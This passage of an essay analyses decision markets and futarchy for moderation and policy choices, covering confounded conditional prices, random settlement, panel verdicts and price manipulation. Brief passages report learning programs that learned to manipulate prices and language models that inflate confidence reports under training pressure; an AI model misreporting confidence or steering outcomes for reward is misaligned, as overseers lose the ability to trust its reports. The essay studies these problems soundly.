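Randomising made the decisions worse. People manipulated about as much under the probabilistic rule, and the computer chose the worse urn 40.2 percent of the time, compared with 21.8 percent under the deterministic rule. But this isn't a fair test of the remedy from 2011. Teschner and colleagues don't describe dividing payments by the chance of selection, and without that a trader still gains from steering the decision. Their rule also chose the lower price far more often than 5 percent of the time. Even the full remedy would have made little difference at the level of manipulation in this experiment. If a rule with scaled payments and a 5 percent chance of choosing the lower price had removed all manipulation, so that the wrong urn had the higher price only 17.4 to 18.9 percent of the time, the computer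 would still have chosen wrongly in 20.7 to 22 percent of rounds.

The second experiment paired 186 new participants, so that each had a live rival in the same markets, and compared only the random and deterministic rules. In rounds where lying could be profitable, prices were 0.6 points closer to the truth under the deterministic rule than under the random rule. Teschner and colleagues conclude that a second trader eliminates manipulation, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that. Its 95 percent margin of error runs from about 10 points closer to 9 points further away, which includes the 7.8-point gap between the same two rules in the first experiment.

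In theory, though, a rival should help. Suppose X has pushed B down to 69 cents and Y, which also estimates B's chance at 80 percent, can trade afterwards. Y can buy B back up to 80 cents and expect to make $3.07 at X's expense. The platform then adopts B, and X's trade in A is void. X therefore expects to lose money on the manipulation if the chance of such a correction is above 41 percent. It can manipulate safely only if it knows that it will trade last, so the organiser should close the market at a random time. The American Civics Exchange, which awarded prizes based on the prices of political contracts at a monthly deadline, switched to a random closing time after traders began pushing prices just before the deadline.

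AI traders may be readier than these participants to exploit the flaw. The three researchers knew exactly how to manipulate the markets, but report that they were still tempted to trade honestly in their trial runs, because pushing a price towards one's own estimate is such a strong habit. A program that learns only from its profits has no such habit. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, let simple learning programs trade on a similar two-urn problem. With random choice and scaled payments, the programs quickly learned to report accurately. When the highest price always won, they learned to manipulate without being programmed to deceive, because they adjusted their reports towards whatever had earned more before. The decisions were often still surprisingly good.

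A language model might trade honestly because of its other training, but its operator can change its trades before submitting them. Adding a second model protects the market only if a different operator runs it. One capable manipulator is enough to distort the result, because the result depends on who makes the last trade, not on how the average trader behaves.

### Judging answers and judging consequences

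The problems with rules A and B all come from the void market, and many questions of value don't need one. The panel can say whether the parasite post should have stayed up even if the platform left it deleted, because the case file contains the post, its context and the platform's policy either way. The contract pays out under both decisions, so X can't avoid the loss on a bad trade by changing what the platform does. The platform can simply restore every post that trades above 50 cents. The same goes for a contest among models, such as Deep Funding, where the jury's answers are used to score every entry, including those the organisers don't use.

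This works only if the decision doesn't affect which cases the panel sees. If the panel heard only appeals from authors whose posts were still down, every post that the market restored would go unreviewed, its trades would be void, and X could again choose which bets to settle. The decision mustn't affect the verdict either. If a restored post leads to threats against the mayor, jurors who know this may say that it should have stayed down. The platform can guard against this hindsight by giving jurors the file as it stood on the day of the decision, without telling them what the platform did.

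A panel of nine people can judge both moderation rules by reading them and voting on each. Both contracts would then pay out, so the platform could safely adopt the rule with the higher price. But the panel can't know from reading rule A how often insults will grow into harassment, or what moderators will count as a threat. A verdict based on a year's experience is possible only for the rule the platform adopts. The market on the other rule would be void, so traders would again have the full incentive to steer the decision.

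| What the panel judges | Can it judge the option that lost? | Does steering pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a post should have stayed up | Yes, from the case file | No, if the sample is random |
| Which of two rules reads better | Yes, from the text | No |
| Whether a rule was acceptable after a year | No | Yes, if the highest price always wins |

The platform might still use the first kind of judgment to help with the second. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, suggest having traders predict a signal that the decision maker will see whichever option she chooses. She uses their forecasts to choose and pays them according to the signal. In simulations where each signal was right two-thirds of the time, learning programs came close to the best decisions possible given their combined information. The platform could use a panel's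 vote on the text of both rules as the signal, but the vote must be a fair guide to how the rules would work in practice. If citizens underestimate how much harassment a lenient rule allows, good traders will predict the underestimate, and the platform will act on it.

If two rules can operate side by side, the platform can postpone the choice. It could randomly assign some of its communities to A and others to B, then ask the panel about both after a year, so that neither market would be void. This is harder for a decision that has to apply to everyone at once, such as whether to require real names.

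Judging answers removes a neutral trader's reason to steer the decision, but a trader who cares about the decision itself still has one. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* shows how to pay such an expert. Suppose X's operator gains $10 if the parasite post goes back up. The platform pays X by a proper scoring rule but deducts $10 whenever it restores the post. Apart from the score, the operator then does equally well under either decision, so honest reporting is again the best strategy.

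The platform would have to know the size of the stake, which operators have a strong incentive to hide. A small mistake does limited harm. If the platform assumes $10 and the stake is really $11, the operator still gains a dollar when the post goes up. Under a quadratic rule scaled so that a perfect forecast earns $100, misreporting by 10 percentage points costs a dollar on average, so X won't shift its report by more than 10 points. Boutilier proves general limits on how far an expert will misreport and how much the decision maker can lose, but these help little if the platform has no idea what the operator wants.

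Training can give a model a stake even if its operator has none. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that may act on their own only if they report enough confidence. Suppose the threshold is 80 percent and an agent's true chance of success is 70 percent. Under the quadratic rule, reporting 80 instead of 70 lowers its average score by 1 percent of the amount at stake. If training rewards independent action by more than that, it favours the inflated report. The researchers found such inflation in language models when they generated several answers and kept the one with the highest combined reward, which can happen without the model intending it. A platform would create the same pressure if it adopted a model's moderation decisions only above a confidence threshold, and then favoured the models whose decisions it had adopted most often.

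## Critiques of futarchy and which of them apply to value judgments

A trader who steers a decision for profit trades against its own beliefs, but conditional prices can mislead the platform even when every trader is honest. The price of a contract on rule A reflects what traders expect in the cases where the platform adopts A, and those cases may differ from the cases where it doesn't in ways that A does not cause.

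Suppose the public mood is equally likely to be lenient or strict. In lenient times, a panel would accept rule A with probability 0.90 and rule B with probability 0.95. In strict times, the figures are 0.50 and 0.60, so B is better in both moods. The platform's managers can sense the mood, and they tend to adopt A when it is lenient. Of the times they adopt A, 80 percent are lenient, and of the times they adopt B, 80 percent are strict. Honest traders who know all this value the contracts at

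A: 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82

B: 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.67

A platform that compares 82 cents with 67 will adopt A, the worse rule. If it chose between the rules by coin toss, the panel would accept A 70 percent of the time and B 77.5 percent. The mood is a confounder, meaning a cause that affects both the decision and the result. A weaker link between mood and choice could also mislead the platform. If 60 percent of A's adoptions came in lenient times and 60 percent of B's in strict times, both contracts would trade at 74 cents. With any stronger link, A would have the higher price.

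### Good news and good effects

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) gives an early example of this. American voters want to know whether electing Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush would make a North Korean nuclear attack more likely. There are seven equally likely scenarios, and the attack happens in two of them whoever is president, so the risk is 2/7 either way. Clinton wins in three of the scenarios and Bush wins in the other four, and each group includes one scenario with an attack. Market prices therefore imply a risk of 1/3 under Clinton and 1/4 under Bush. They differ because whether Kim Jong-un stays in power affects both the election and the attack. The traders already know all of these probabilities, so better information wouldn't correct the prices.

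In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld linked the problem to a dispute in decision theory. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news, while causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects. Futarchy follows the evidential theory, since it adopts the policy whose adoption would be the best news about national welfare. The blogger Dynomight argued in 2022 that conditional prices don't show what a decision causes. According to Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Dynomight later found that Anders_H and Abram Demski had already made essentially the same point, then wrote another post calling it futarchy's "fundamental flaw."

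Hanson had already listed the problem as "decision selection bias" in *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides from 2002. In his later example, a board knows exactly what a company would be worth with and without its chief executive, while traders know only a range of possibilities. The prices can favour keeping the chief executive even though the traders' best information favours dismissal. *Decision Selection Bias* presents this as a worst case and concludes from plots of other cases that the problem is rare. But the plots can't show how often decision makers know something that traders don't, and platform managers who read user complaints every day probably know such things.

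One remedy, which Anders_H suggests, is to control for the confounder by running separate markets for each of its possible states. The platform could open markets on A with a lenient public and A with a strict public, two more for B, and one on which mood the public will be in. Weighting the prices by the chance of each mood gives 0.70 for A and 0.775 for B, the same values as if a coin toss chose the rule. However, each additional yes-or-no confounder doubles the number of markets. Ten confounders would require 1,024 markets for each rule, nearly all of them void. AI traders might be cheap enough to make that practical, but somebody would still have to list the right confounders and certify which mood the public was in.

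### When the market alone decides

Anders_H's main remedy, which Hanson shares, is to let the market make the decision. If the platform commits to adopting the rule with the higher price, its managers' sense of the mood can influence the choice only through the price. If managers insist on deciding, Hanson would let them trade, so the prices reflect what they know.

Dynomight replied with a thought experiment about two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. The organiser will flip the coin whose contract has the higher price, pay a dollar per contract if it lands heads, and refund all bets on the other coin. Before trading ends, the organiser will reveal which kind of coin B is. Before the reveal, a trader should be willing to pay nearly a dollar for a contract on B, because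 if B turns out to be the tails coin, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund.

Bolton Bailey ran this as an experiment on the prediction site Manifold. It was one of several attempts to settle the dispute there that *Manifold Becomes a Battleground for a Long-Standing Debate* covers. Before the reveal, traders bid B far above A, although everyone knew that A was more likely to land heads. After the reveal, the closing prices were right. The early prices were useless as a guide to which coin was better, but the organiser didn't act on them, so both sides can claim some support from the experiment.

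Dynomight's second version removes that protection. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser immediately flips the coin with the higher price, and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals what B is. In about 100 of every 200 such games, the flip comes before any reveal, and B lands heads in 59 of them. In the other 100, the reveal comes first, and bets on B stand only in the 59 where it is the heads coin. Bets on B therefore stand in 159 games and win in 118, so the contract is worth 74 cents. If the flip comes before the reveal, the organiser chooses B over a coin that is slightly better. The mistake can be much larger, since a trick coin with only a 45 percent chance of being the heads coin would trade at 62 cents, still above A.

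Hanson accepts both examples. He says the bias arises when somebody learns something after traders set a price but before the decision is made. To avoid this, he advises the organiser to announce when the decision will be made, use prices from a short period just before it, and pay traders extra for bringing their information beforehand. If nobody knows when the decision will have to be made, the organiser can hold a market just before each possible date, with "wait" as a third option.

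So letting the market decide doesn't always remove the flaw. It remains if traders set the relevant price before they know which option will win, and learning the winner would change their estimate of how well an option would do. This can happen when the organiser averages prices over a long period, as in Buterin's bailout example, where economic news could easily arrive during the two weeks. It can also happen when traders still have private information as the market closes, because the winning option then reveals something about what other traders knew.

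A random closing time protects against last-minute steering, but it can bring the flaw back because no one can predict when the decision will be made. The platform can reduce both problems by closing at a random time within a single hour when it expects no news.

Dynomight also proved that changing the payouts can't fix the problem if a low final price always cancels the bets. Suppose two traders each think there is a 50 percent chance that A's final price will be too low for adoption. Both think the panel would accept A 80 percent of the time if the price ended high enough. If it ended too low, one thinks the panel would accept A 70 percent of the time and the other thinks 20 percent. Their overall estimates are therefore 75 and 50 percent, but they will pay the same price for the contract whatever the payout formula, because they agree about every case in which the bets stand.

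The proof is sound, but a platform can choose well without an accurate estimate for every option, as long as the best option has the highest price. The proof doesn't apply if the platform sometimes adopts a rule regardless of its price, because a low price then no longer guarantees a refund.

### Settling only the random cases

Randomizing some decisions can also separate the choice from the mood, but only if the platform settles the right bets. The table shows what the contracts on rules A and B would be worth if a coin toss replaced the managers' choice in 5 percent of cases.

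| Which bets stand | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| No coin tosses, all bets on the adopted rule stand | 82 cents | 67 cents |
| Coin tosses in 5 percent of cases, all bets on the adopted rule stand | 81.4 cents | 67.5 cents |
| Coin tosses in 5 percent of cases, only bets in those cases stand | 70 cents | 77.5 cents |

In the second row, the managers still make nearly all the choices that traders bet on, so the prices hardly change. In the third row, the platform refunds every bet in the other 95 percent of cases, but it can still use the prices to decide those cases. The remedy for steering, which divides payments by each rule's chance of adoption, would also correct the prices if the platform knew that chance in each mood.

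*No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* (EDT is evidential decision theory) proposes the approach in the third row with a random share of only 0.1 percent. As with the panel's sampled cases, the organiser would have to offer more money, here raising the subsidy from $10,000 to $10 million, but the post estimates that an insurer could cover the risk for about $10,010. Alternatively, the organiser could run 1,000 markets and settle one at random.

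The post also argues that ordinary markets already work this way to some extent, because people in power are unpredictable. Its example is that when Donald Trump announced tariffs, markets moved only about 10 percent as much as they would have if traders had expected the tariffs to stay. This argument is weaker because a little randomness barely helps if all bets stand, as the second row shows, and because a politician's reasons, unlike a coin toss, may be related to the result.

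Random settlement also requires the organiser to control the decision. One commenter wanted to know how likely Apple would be to win if it sued him, but he can't make Apple decide at random whether to sue. A platform can randomise decisions about its own rules, but not parliament's decision on a new law that the platform expects to pass.

Hanson has suggested that the organiser randomly reject only 5 percent of the changes it would otherwise accept. A commenter asked whether bets would also have to be conditional on the decision being random, and they would. Suppose A is the old rule and B is the proposed change. If bets on A stand whenever A stays in force, the random rejections lower A's price only from 82 cents to about 81. If bets on A stand only after a random rejection, its price is 58 cents. This can be fairly compared with B's 67 cents, because both prices then apply to occasions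 on which the managers would have chosen B. The platform would correctly conclude that the change was an improvement on those occasions.

### A bronze bull in Times Square

In the examples so far, the confounder comes from outside the market. An essay posted on LessWrong in January 2026 argues that traders can create one themselves. In its main example, the government considers spending half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity, which would slightly reduce national welfare. Suppose traders believe that a market would approve the statue only when the economy was strong. They would then treat approval as a sign of a strong economy and pay more for the contract conditional on approval, so the government would build the bull. Similarly, the market could reject a useful bailout if traders took its approval as a sign that a crisis was coming.

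The belief needs no basis as long as traders share it. Economists call this a sunspot equilibrium, an outcome that persists only because everybody expects it. According to the essay, informed traders would benefit from the belief. A trader who knows that bad times are ahead could put all her money on the option that bad times make more likely, instead of splitting it between two markets and getting half back unused. The essay calls futarchy a parasite because the traders keep the profits while the public pays for the statue.

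In the essay's simple model, good and bad times are equally likely, and welfare is 0.5 higher in good times. If the market approves the bull 80 percent of the time in good times and 20 percent in bad, expected welfare is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 0.30, higher given approval than given rejection, before counting any effect of the statue. The market would therefore approve a statue that reduced welfare by almost 0.30. Deciding 5 percent of cases by coin toss, with all bets standing, lowers this figure only to 0.285.

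However, the model assumes that approval depends on the state of the economy without showing how trading would produce that link. If the market alone decides and everyone can see the closing prices, traders already know which option will win, so they learn nothing new when it does. They can price the winning option correctly and still misprice the losing one, because nobody will ever settle bets on it.

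Suppose the mood is lenient and every trader knows it, so A trades at its correct price of 90 cents. The traders also all believe that B could win only in strict times, so they price it at 60 cents, although its true chance of paying out is 95 percent. Model X can buy B until its price reaches 91 cents. That purchase makes B win even though the mood is lenient, so X's shares are worth 95 cents each. In an LMSR market with b at $100, X spends about $149 and expects to make about $32.

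The shared belief therefore survives only if no trader has both the money and the confidence to bet against it. Traders are least confident when each knows something different, because X can't rule out that the people selling B know something it doesn't. The essay also predicts the largest bias in this situation, which is a problem because a market's main purpose is to combine scattered information. AI models trained on similar data probably have less private information, which reduces this problem but also leaves the market less to combine.

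The essay's only field evidence comes from Ford, which in the mid-2000s let employees bet on whether customers would like proposed car features if the company tested them. Traders overpriced the weaker features. The essay suggests they reasoned that a feature must have some merit if managers chose to test it. But Ford later told researchers that it never showed customers some features in the data, and that it might have refunded bets on them instead of settling them at zero. If so, traders who seemed to overpay may not have lost anything.

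Settling only random cases would break the link between approval and the economy. But according to the essay, it would also make it cheap for a rich company to push prices, since the company gets nearly all of its bets back. Honest traders could trade against the company, but they would have to tie up money in bets that almost never settle. A commenter proposed letting traders post collateral in the form of claims that pay only if the case settles, instead of cash. If a case has a 0.5 percent chance of settling, a claim that pays a dollar in that event should cost about half a cent.

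### Panel verdicts with and without a condition

The whole dispute concerns bets that depend on a decision. The contract on the parasite post doesn't depend on one. Betting on a panel verdict therefore avoids both the original flaw and the bronze bull problem for individual cases, provided the platform picks the reviewed cases at random.

If the cases reviewed aren't a random sample, market prices are conditional on review as well. Suppose a post has a 20 percent chance of leading to threats. The panel has a 30 percent chance of approving of leaving it up if threats follow and an 80 percent chance if they don't, which makes 70 percent overall. But if the panel hears only cases that led to threats, and the platform refunds the other bets, traders will value the contract at 30 cents. The platform will then delete a post that the panel would probably have wanted to keep.

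A verdict on a rule after a year in force is still conditional on the rule being adopted, so the flaw remains, and it may be worse than in Hanson's futarchy. The public mood influences both which rule is chosen and what the panel thinks of it, but it affects GDP only indirectly, if at all. In the worked example, a change of mood shifts the chance of acceptance by 35 or 40 percentage points, while a better rule adds only 5 or 10. The platform is also likely to use the market for close decisions, where a small bias is enough to reverse the ranking.

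A panel can also react to the price itself, which GDP statisticians don't do. Suppose citizens would accept a rule 40 percent of the time on its merits, but 70 percent of the time if they learned that its price had been above 50 cents. Prices of 40 and 70 cents would then both be accurate, and traders could converge on either. Random settlement wouldn't help, because the panel would see the same price in the random cases.

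A commenter on *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* found a similar difficulty in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that you will not take a second box. Random settlement led the market to favor taking both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends, only if the predictor couldn't foresee the random choices. The platform can avoid this difficulty more simply by keeping prices from the panel until it has voted.

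### Whether values and beliefs can be separated

Futarchy needs voters to settle on a goal before traders bet on how to reach it. Hanson's *Response to Suri Re Futarchy* lists ten objections from the critic Sunil Suri. One is that voters might not be able to agree on a single value, and that the campaign to choose one would suffer from the same misinformation and bias that futarchy is supposed to fix. For example, a citizen may vote for GDP as the goal only because she believes that growth reduces poverty. If she is wrong, her vote rests on a mistaken belief that no trader is paid to correct.

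Hanson answers that any consistent way of making decisions has to combine all values on one scale. He also says that a reform doesn't need to improve how people vote on values, as long as it doesn't make that worse. The first point is standard decision theory, although a commenter replied that whole schools of philosophy reject a single scale. The second point is weaker than it looks. In *My Best Idea* (2026), Hanson imagines a government that reliably achieves any feasible goal it is given. Giving that government the wrong goal would do more harm than it does now, even if people voted exactly as they do today.

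A panel verdict removes the need to separate values from beliefs, because the panel uses both when it judges a rule. But separating them has an advantage. A market on the harassment rate rewards traders for knowing the true rate, even if most citizens are mistaken about it.

The platform could restore part of the separation between facts and values by using two steps. Traders would forecast the harassment rate and the number of deleted posts under each rule, and the panel would say which combination it preferred. This would leave out anything the statistics don't capture, such as whether people feel able to criticise the mayor. Telling the panel the measured results before it votes would be simpler, but some jurors may not believe them.

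Every prediction market relies on some human judgment. Hanson notes that even a bet on a matter of fact pays out according to "some official final judgment" about it. But the judges of a horse race rarely disagree, and a losing bettor can check their ruling against a photograph.

Ralph Merkle proposed a variant of futarchy that is closer to using panel verdicts. It replaces the official welfare measure with yearly input from every citizen. In *Merkle's Futarchy*, Hanson objects that this removes a safeguard, because he had deliberately kept elected representatives in charge of defining and measuring welfare. A platform that settles bets on panel verdicts lacks the same safeguard unless it appoints someone to check whether the panel is still answering the question the community meant to ask.

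### When the measure becomes the target

Suri also invokes Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people try to maximise it. A government that promised to raise GDP might sell off forests that GDP doesn't count. Hanson replies that every system uses some indicator to decide who wins. Democracies use votes, which politicians already try to game. He would limit the damage by using one standard measure for nearly all large decisions, and special measures only for choices too small to affect it.

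Loopholes are harder to exploit with a panel than with a fixed formula. If reported harassment fell because the platform had hidden the complaint button, nine citizens who knew about the button could refuse to give credit for the fall. But they can judge only what they see, so rule designers have an incentive to make the file look good. Somebody also has to write a new question for each decision, so the platform loses the protection of a standard measure. Asking whether a rule was acceptable could produce a different winner from asking whether it was better than the old one.

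The damage grows with the number of rules the platform considers. Suppose rules vary equally in merit and superficial appeal, the two are unrelated, and the panel judges each rule by their sum. On average, half of the winning rule's lead over a typical rule then comes from superficial appeal. The winner's appeal is 0.4 standard deviations above average if the platform chooses between two rules, and about 1.8 if it chooses among 100. The winner's merit rises by the same amount, so searching more widely still helps in this example. But a model can draft hundreds of rules and test each against a simulated panel, and it may be easier to improve how a rule sounds than how it works. Betting on a panel verdict therefore reduces the problem of crude loopholes but makes persuasive presentation a bigger problem.

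### Money and equal votes

Everybody has one vote in an election, but people with more money can buy more contracts in a market. Suri argues that the rich would take part more than others and could buy the policies they want. Hanson answers that the vote on values would stay as equal as it is now, and that betting would replace channels that elites already dominate, such as lobbying, think tanks and the press, so he sees no reason to expect elites to have more influence than they do today. He also expects attempts to manipulate prices to attract traders who profit by correcting them, but this depends on who those traders are and how much money they have.

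Wealth affects prices even when nobody tries to manipulate them. Suppose X has $9,000 and estimates an 80 percent chance that the panel will restore a post, while Z has $1,000 and estimates 30 percent. If both bet to maximise the long-run growth of their money, the price will be the average of their estimates weighted by wealth, or 75 cents. If the panel upholds the deletion, X's wealth falls to $7,200 and Z's rises to $2,800, so Z's estimate counts for 28 percent of the next price instead of 10. Verdicts gradually shift influence to whoever predicts the panel best, but if the panel reviews only 5 percent of cases and the rest end in ordinary refunds, a rich model's errors could shape about 20 decisions before one of them cost it money.

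The objection about wealth therefore still applies to the traders, although they don't profit from their own values. A rich operator who prefers strict moderation loses money by betting on it when the panel is lenient. Equality among citizens fares less well, because Hanson's answer to Suri relies on a vote on values that is open to everyone, and a panel replaces that vote with the judgments of a few people. Fifty cases with nine jurors each provide 450 seats, so a random draw on a platform with ten million users gives each user an equal chance of a seat, but only about 1 in 22,000.

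### What a price can't justify

Suri's last objection is that markets would erode the equality and mass participation that give democracy its power. Hanson answers that the present system is unequal too, which addresses who has influence but not why the losing side should accept the result. People who lose an election at least had a vote, and the winners had to make their case in public. Traders who set a price of 65 cents don't have to give their reasons, which may be bad.

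A panel helps with this, because the citizens on it can explain their verdict and other citizens can imagine having served. But the people who wrote the 950 posts that the panel never reviews get only a forecast, from models whose operators they have never heard of. They may be dissatisfied even if the forecast is accurate, just as a defendant wouldn't accept a conviction based on a reliable prediction of the jury's verdict.

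The platform could let any author demand a hearing before the authority on which the forecast depends, and most might not use this right if the forecasts had a good record. But the platform should pay traders only on its random sample, not on these appeals. Authors will appeal when a decision has gone against them and they expect to overturn it, so the appealed cases won't be typical. Settling bets on them would bring back the same selection bias as reviewing only posts that led to threats.

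Somebody also has to decide which proposals reach the market. *Futarchy Is Insecure Without a Trusted Gatekeeper* argues that markets on the value of a crypto token can't yet run safely unless human reviewers screen proposals. If a platform for value judgments also needs such reviewers, users have to accept the reviewers' authority as well as the panel's, and a market price can't establish the authority of either group.

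## Manipulating the price, the panel or the settlement

Suppose a gossip site would earn an extra $10,000 if the platform adopted rule A, the lenient rule on insults. The panel has a 50 percent chance of accepting A and a 75 percent chance of accepting rule B, and honest traders have priced the contracts at 50 and 75 cents. The site can buy contracts on A until they cost more than those on B. It can also sway the citizens who give the verdict, or tamper with the step that turns the verdict into payments. Traders in earlier examples steered decisions to win their bets, but this site is willing to lose its bets as long as it loses less than $10,000.

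### Why a manipulator can make prices more accurate

Suppose the site buys A up to 80 cents in an LMSR market with b at $100. A trader who knows that A's chance is 50 percent can sell it back down to 50 cents for an expected profit of about $22. If the site buys again, it offers other traders another $22. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models how such losses can improve prices. In the model, traders correct for the push they expect, so if they think a manipulator will add ten points, they subtract ten. Only an unexpected push moves the price, and informed traders profit by reversing it. The less certain traders are about the price the manipulator wants, the larger these profits are. Larger profits encourage more informed trading, which can make the price more accurate on average. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson welcomes wealthy manipulators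 to markets on climate change, provided almost anyone can trade.

The argument holds only if there are well-funded traders who can tell the site's purchases from real news, and if correcting the price is profitable, which isn't always true in a conditional market. Suppose the platform always adopts the rule with the higher price. A trader who sells A until its price falls from 80 cents to 76 expects to make about $6.50, because A still wins and her bets stand. If she sells until the price reaches 50 cents, B wins, the platform refunds her trades and she makes nothing. She does best by leaving A just ahead of B, so the site gets its rule. If the panel instead votes on the text of both rules, her bets stand whichever rule wins, and she can expect to make the full $22.

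### Manipulators in the laboratory

*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) reviews earlier experiments in which manipulators failed. In one (Hanson, Oprea and Porter, 2006), people traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half the traders knew one amount it wouldn't pay and the rest knew another, so together they had enough information to work out what it would pay. Some traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median price. The others knew these traders would push the price up and allowed for it, so the manipulation didn't work.

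In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who guessed the asset's value from its price. Manipulators earned more when more observers guessed a target value. The manipulators tried to move prices but didn't make the observers less accurate. However, each manipulator bore the losses on his own trades while all shared the benefit, so each had a reason to leave the expensive trading to the others.

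Deck and colleagues ran an experiment without these restraints. Eight traders bet on which of two events had occurred, and each had a private clue that was right two-thirds of the time. Forecasters watched the market and divided their money between the two events. In most rounds, one manipulator knew the answer and held a third of the market's money. His earnings depended only on how much the forecasters put on the wrong event, so trading losses cost him nothing.

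The correlation between the average price and the price that all eight clues together implied was 0.69 in markets without manipulators, 0.59 in a version with extra cash but no manipulators, and 0.02 with manipulators. Forecasters with no earlier experience did worse than if they had guessed, putting more money on an event when it was false than when it was true. The manipulators made trading profits in almost 70 percent of their rounds, while the ordinary traders lost an average of 9 percent of their money.

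The forecasters still had one useful signal, the balance of open offers to buy or sell. Manipulators took part in 57 percent of trades but posted only 22 percent of these offers, and the most successful forecasters watched the balance instead of the price. An LMSR has no such offers. The experiment is limited, though, because each version used only one group of eight traders and a manipulator who knows the answer is in a better position than the gossip site.

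Fear of manipulation can also do harm. In an experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021, *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*), managers made too little use of prices when manipulators were in the market. They also chose worse policies when they merely suspected manipulation. A platform that has promised to follow the price can't discount it, but users may stop trusting its decisions.

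### How long a push lasts

Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, studied attempts to move election prices on Wall Street between 1880 and 1944 and in two modern markets. They also placed 15 bets in the Iowa market on the 2000 presidential election. In a later version, which Deck and colleagues quote, they conclude that almost every attack moved prices at first, but that prices soon returned close to their earlier levels. However, nobody knows where prices would have gone without the historical attacks.

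Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, avoided this problem by choosing at random which prices to push. They used 817 markets on Manifold, whose users trade in a currency that they could at the time convert into donations to charity. Their trades raised the price 5 points in a third of the markets and lowered it 5 points in another third, and they left the rest alone. They skipped any market where moving the price would have cost more than the equivalent of two dollars. The gap between the raised and lowered prices began at 10 points and shrank to about 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after a month and 5.6 after 60 days.

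Prices recovered faster in busier markets. Traders undid 33 percent of the push in a week in markets with more traders than the median, compared with 17 percent in the others. They undid 47 percent in markets on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, compared with 23 percent elsewhere, although this difference could be due to chance. Traders betting on how nine citizens will vote would rarely have a second forecast to check the price against. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, where an average trade of $15.72 moved the price by 4 points. Other traders again undid only part of the push over the following six days.

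In their model, a manipulator's effect on the price can last for two reasons. Cautious traders risk only some of their money to correct it, and some of them treat the new price as evidence and change their own estimates. The price is harder to manipulate when traders already agree with one another. AI models with similar estimates may therefore resist manipulation well, but they would resist the correction of a shared mistake just as strongly.

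A small change in price can be enough to change a close decision. If the panel has a 45 percent chance of restoring a post and the platform restores every post priced above 50 cents, a manipulator only needs to move the price from 45 to 51 cents. With b at $100, that costs 72 cents on average.

Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, used simulations to study larger manipulators. They gave one trader a fixed, wrong estimate and a large share of the money, and had 100 well-informed traders bet against it. In a simplified version of the model, the lasting error in the price is

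price error = manipulator's share of the money × error in its estimate

By this formula, a trader who bets as if A were certain to be accepted would need 60 percent of the market's money to hold A's price at 80 cents instead of 50. In the simulations, a manipulator whose estimate was 10 points too high needed about 40 percent of the money to distort the price noticeably. Prices recovered more slowly when the other traders were slow to change their minds or based their own estimates almost entirely on the market price.

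### Attacks that make use of the proposal

A manipulator who also writes the proposal has more options. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes five attacks on organisations that issue a crypto token. These organisations adopt a proposal if the market values their token at least 2 percent higher with it than without it. Bets conditional on adoption are void if the proposal is rejected, so a failed attack costs its author little more than the submission fee.

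The simplest attack is to outspend the opposition. Suppose a consultant asks for $1 million for useless work. The token would be worth 98 cents if the proposal passed, and it trades at $1 in the market conditional on the proposal failing. To get the proposal passed, the consultant has to hold the token's price in the other market, conditional on passing, at $1.02. He therefore pays 4 cents too much for every token that others sell him. If they sell 10 million, he loses $400,000 on the trades and still gains $600,000 overall. His opponents would have to sell 25 million to wipe out his profit, and many holders would rather keep their tokens than sell because of a small loss.

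A proposer can also decide later whether to do the work. Suppose he asks $300,000 for a partnership that would cost him $180,000 to deliver. If he doesn't deliver, he will have overpaid by 3 cents for each token he bought to defend the price. If opponents sell 4 million tokens and he buys them all, he loses $120,000 by not delivering, which is less than the work would cost, so he skips it. If they sell 10 million, he would lose $300,000, so he does the work, and the tokens are then worth what he paid.

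Vagueness discourages people from betting against a proposal. Suppose a sceptic who sells a million tokens would make $26,000 if the hidden details are bad and lose $60,000 if they are good. If she thinks there is a 40 percent chance that they are good, she expects to lose $8,400 by selling, so she doesn't sell even though she thinks the proposal is probably bad.

In the fourth attack, the proposer exploits the selection bias from the two-coin example by submitting a plan before an important detail is known. In the post, one such plan would lose the organisation $280,000 on average, but its conditional price could clear the hurdle.

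The last attack is a threat. A company asks for $500,000 for a service worth $100,000, and says it will withdraw its existing support if the organisation refuses. The threat lowers the token's value to 96.5 cents if the organisation refuses, compared with 99 cents if it accepts, so the proposal passes. The prices are accurate, because giving in is better for the organisation than losing the support. It would do better if everyone knew it never gave in, but it can't commit to that while its rule is to adopt whichever option has the higher price.

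Enforceable contracts would help against missing work, and letting people without tokens bet against a proposal would help against the consultant. Settling only random cases would remove the selection bias. The post recommends having reviewers reject vague proposals and threats before trading starts, but these reviewers could approve their own harmful proposals and block rival ones.

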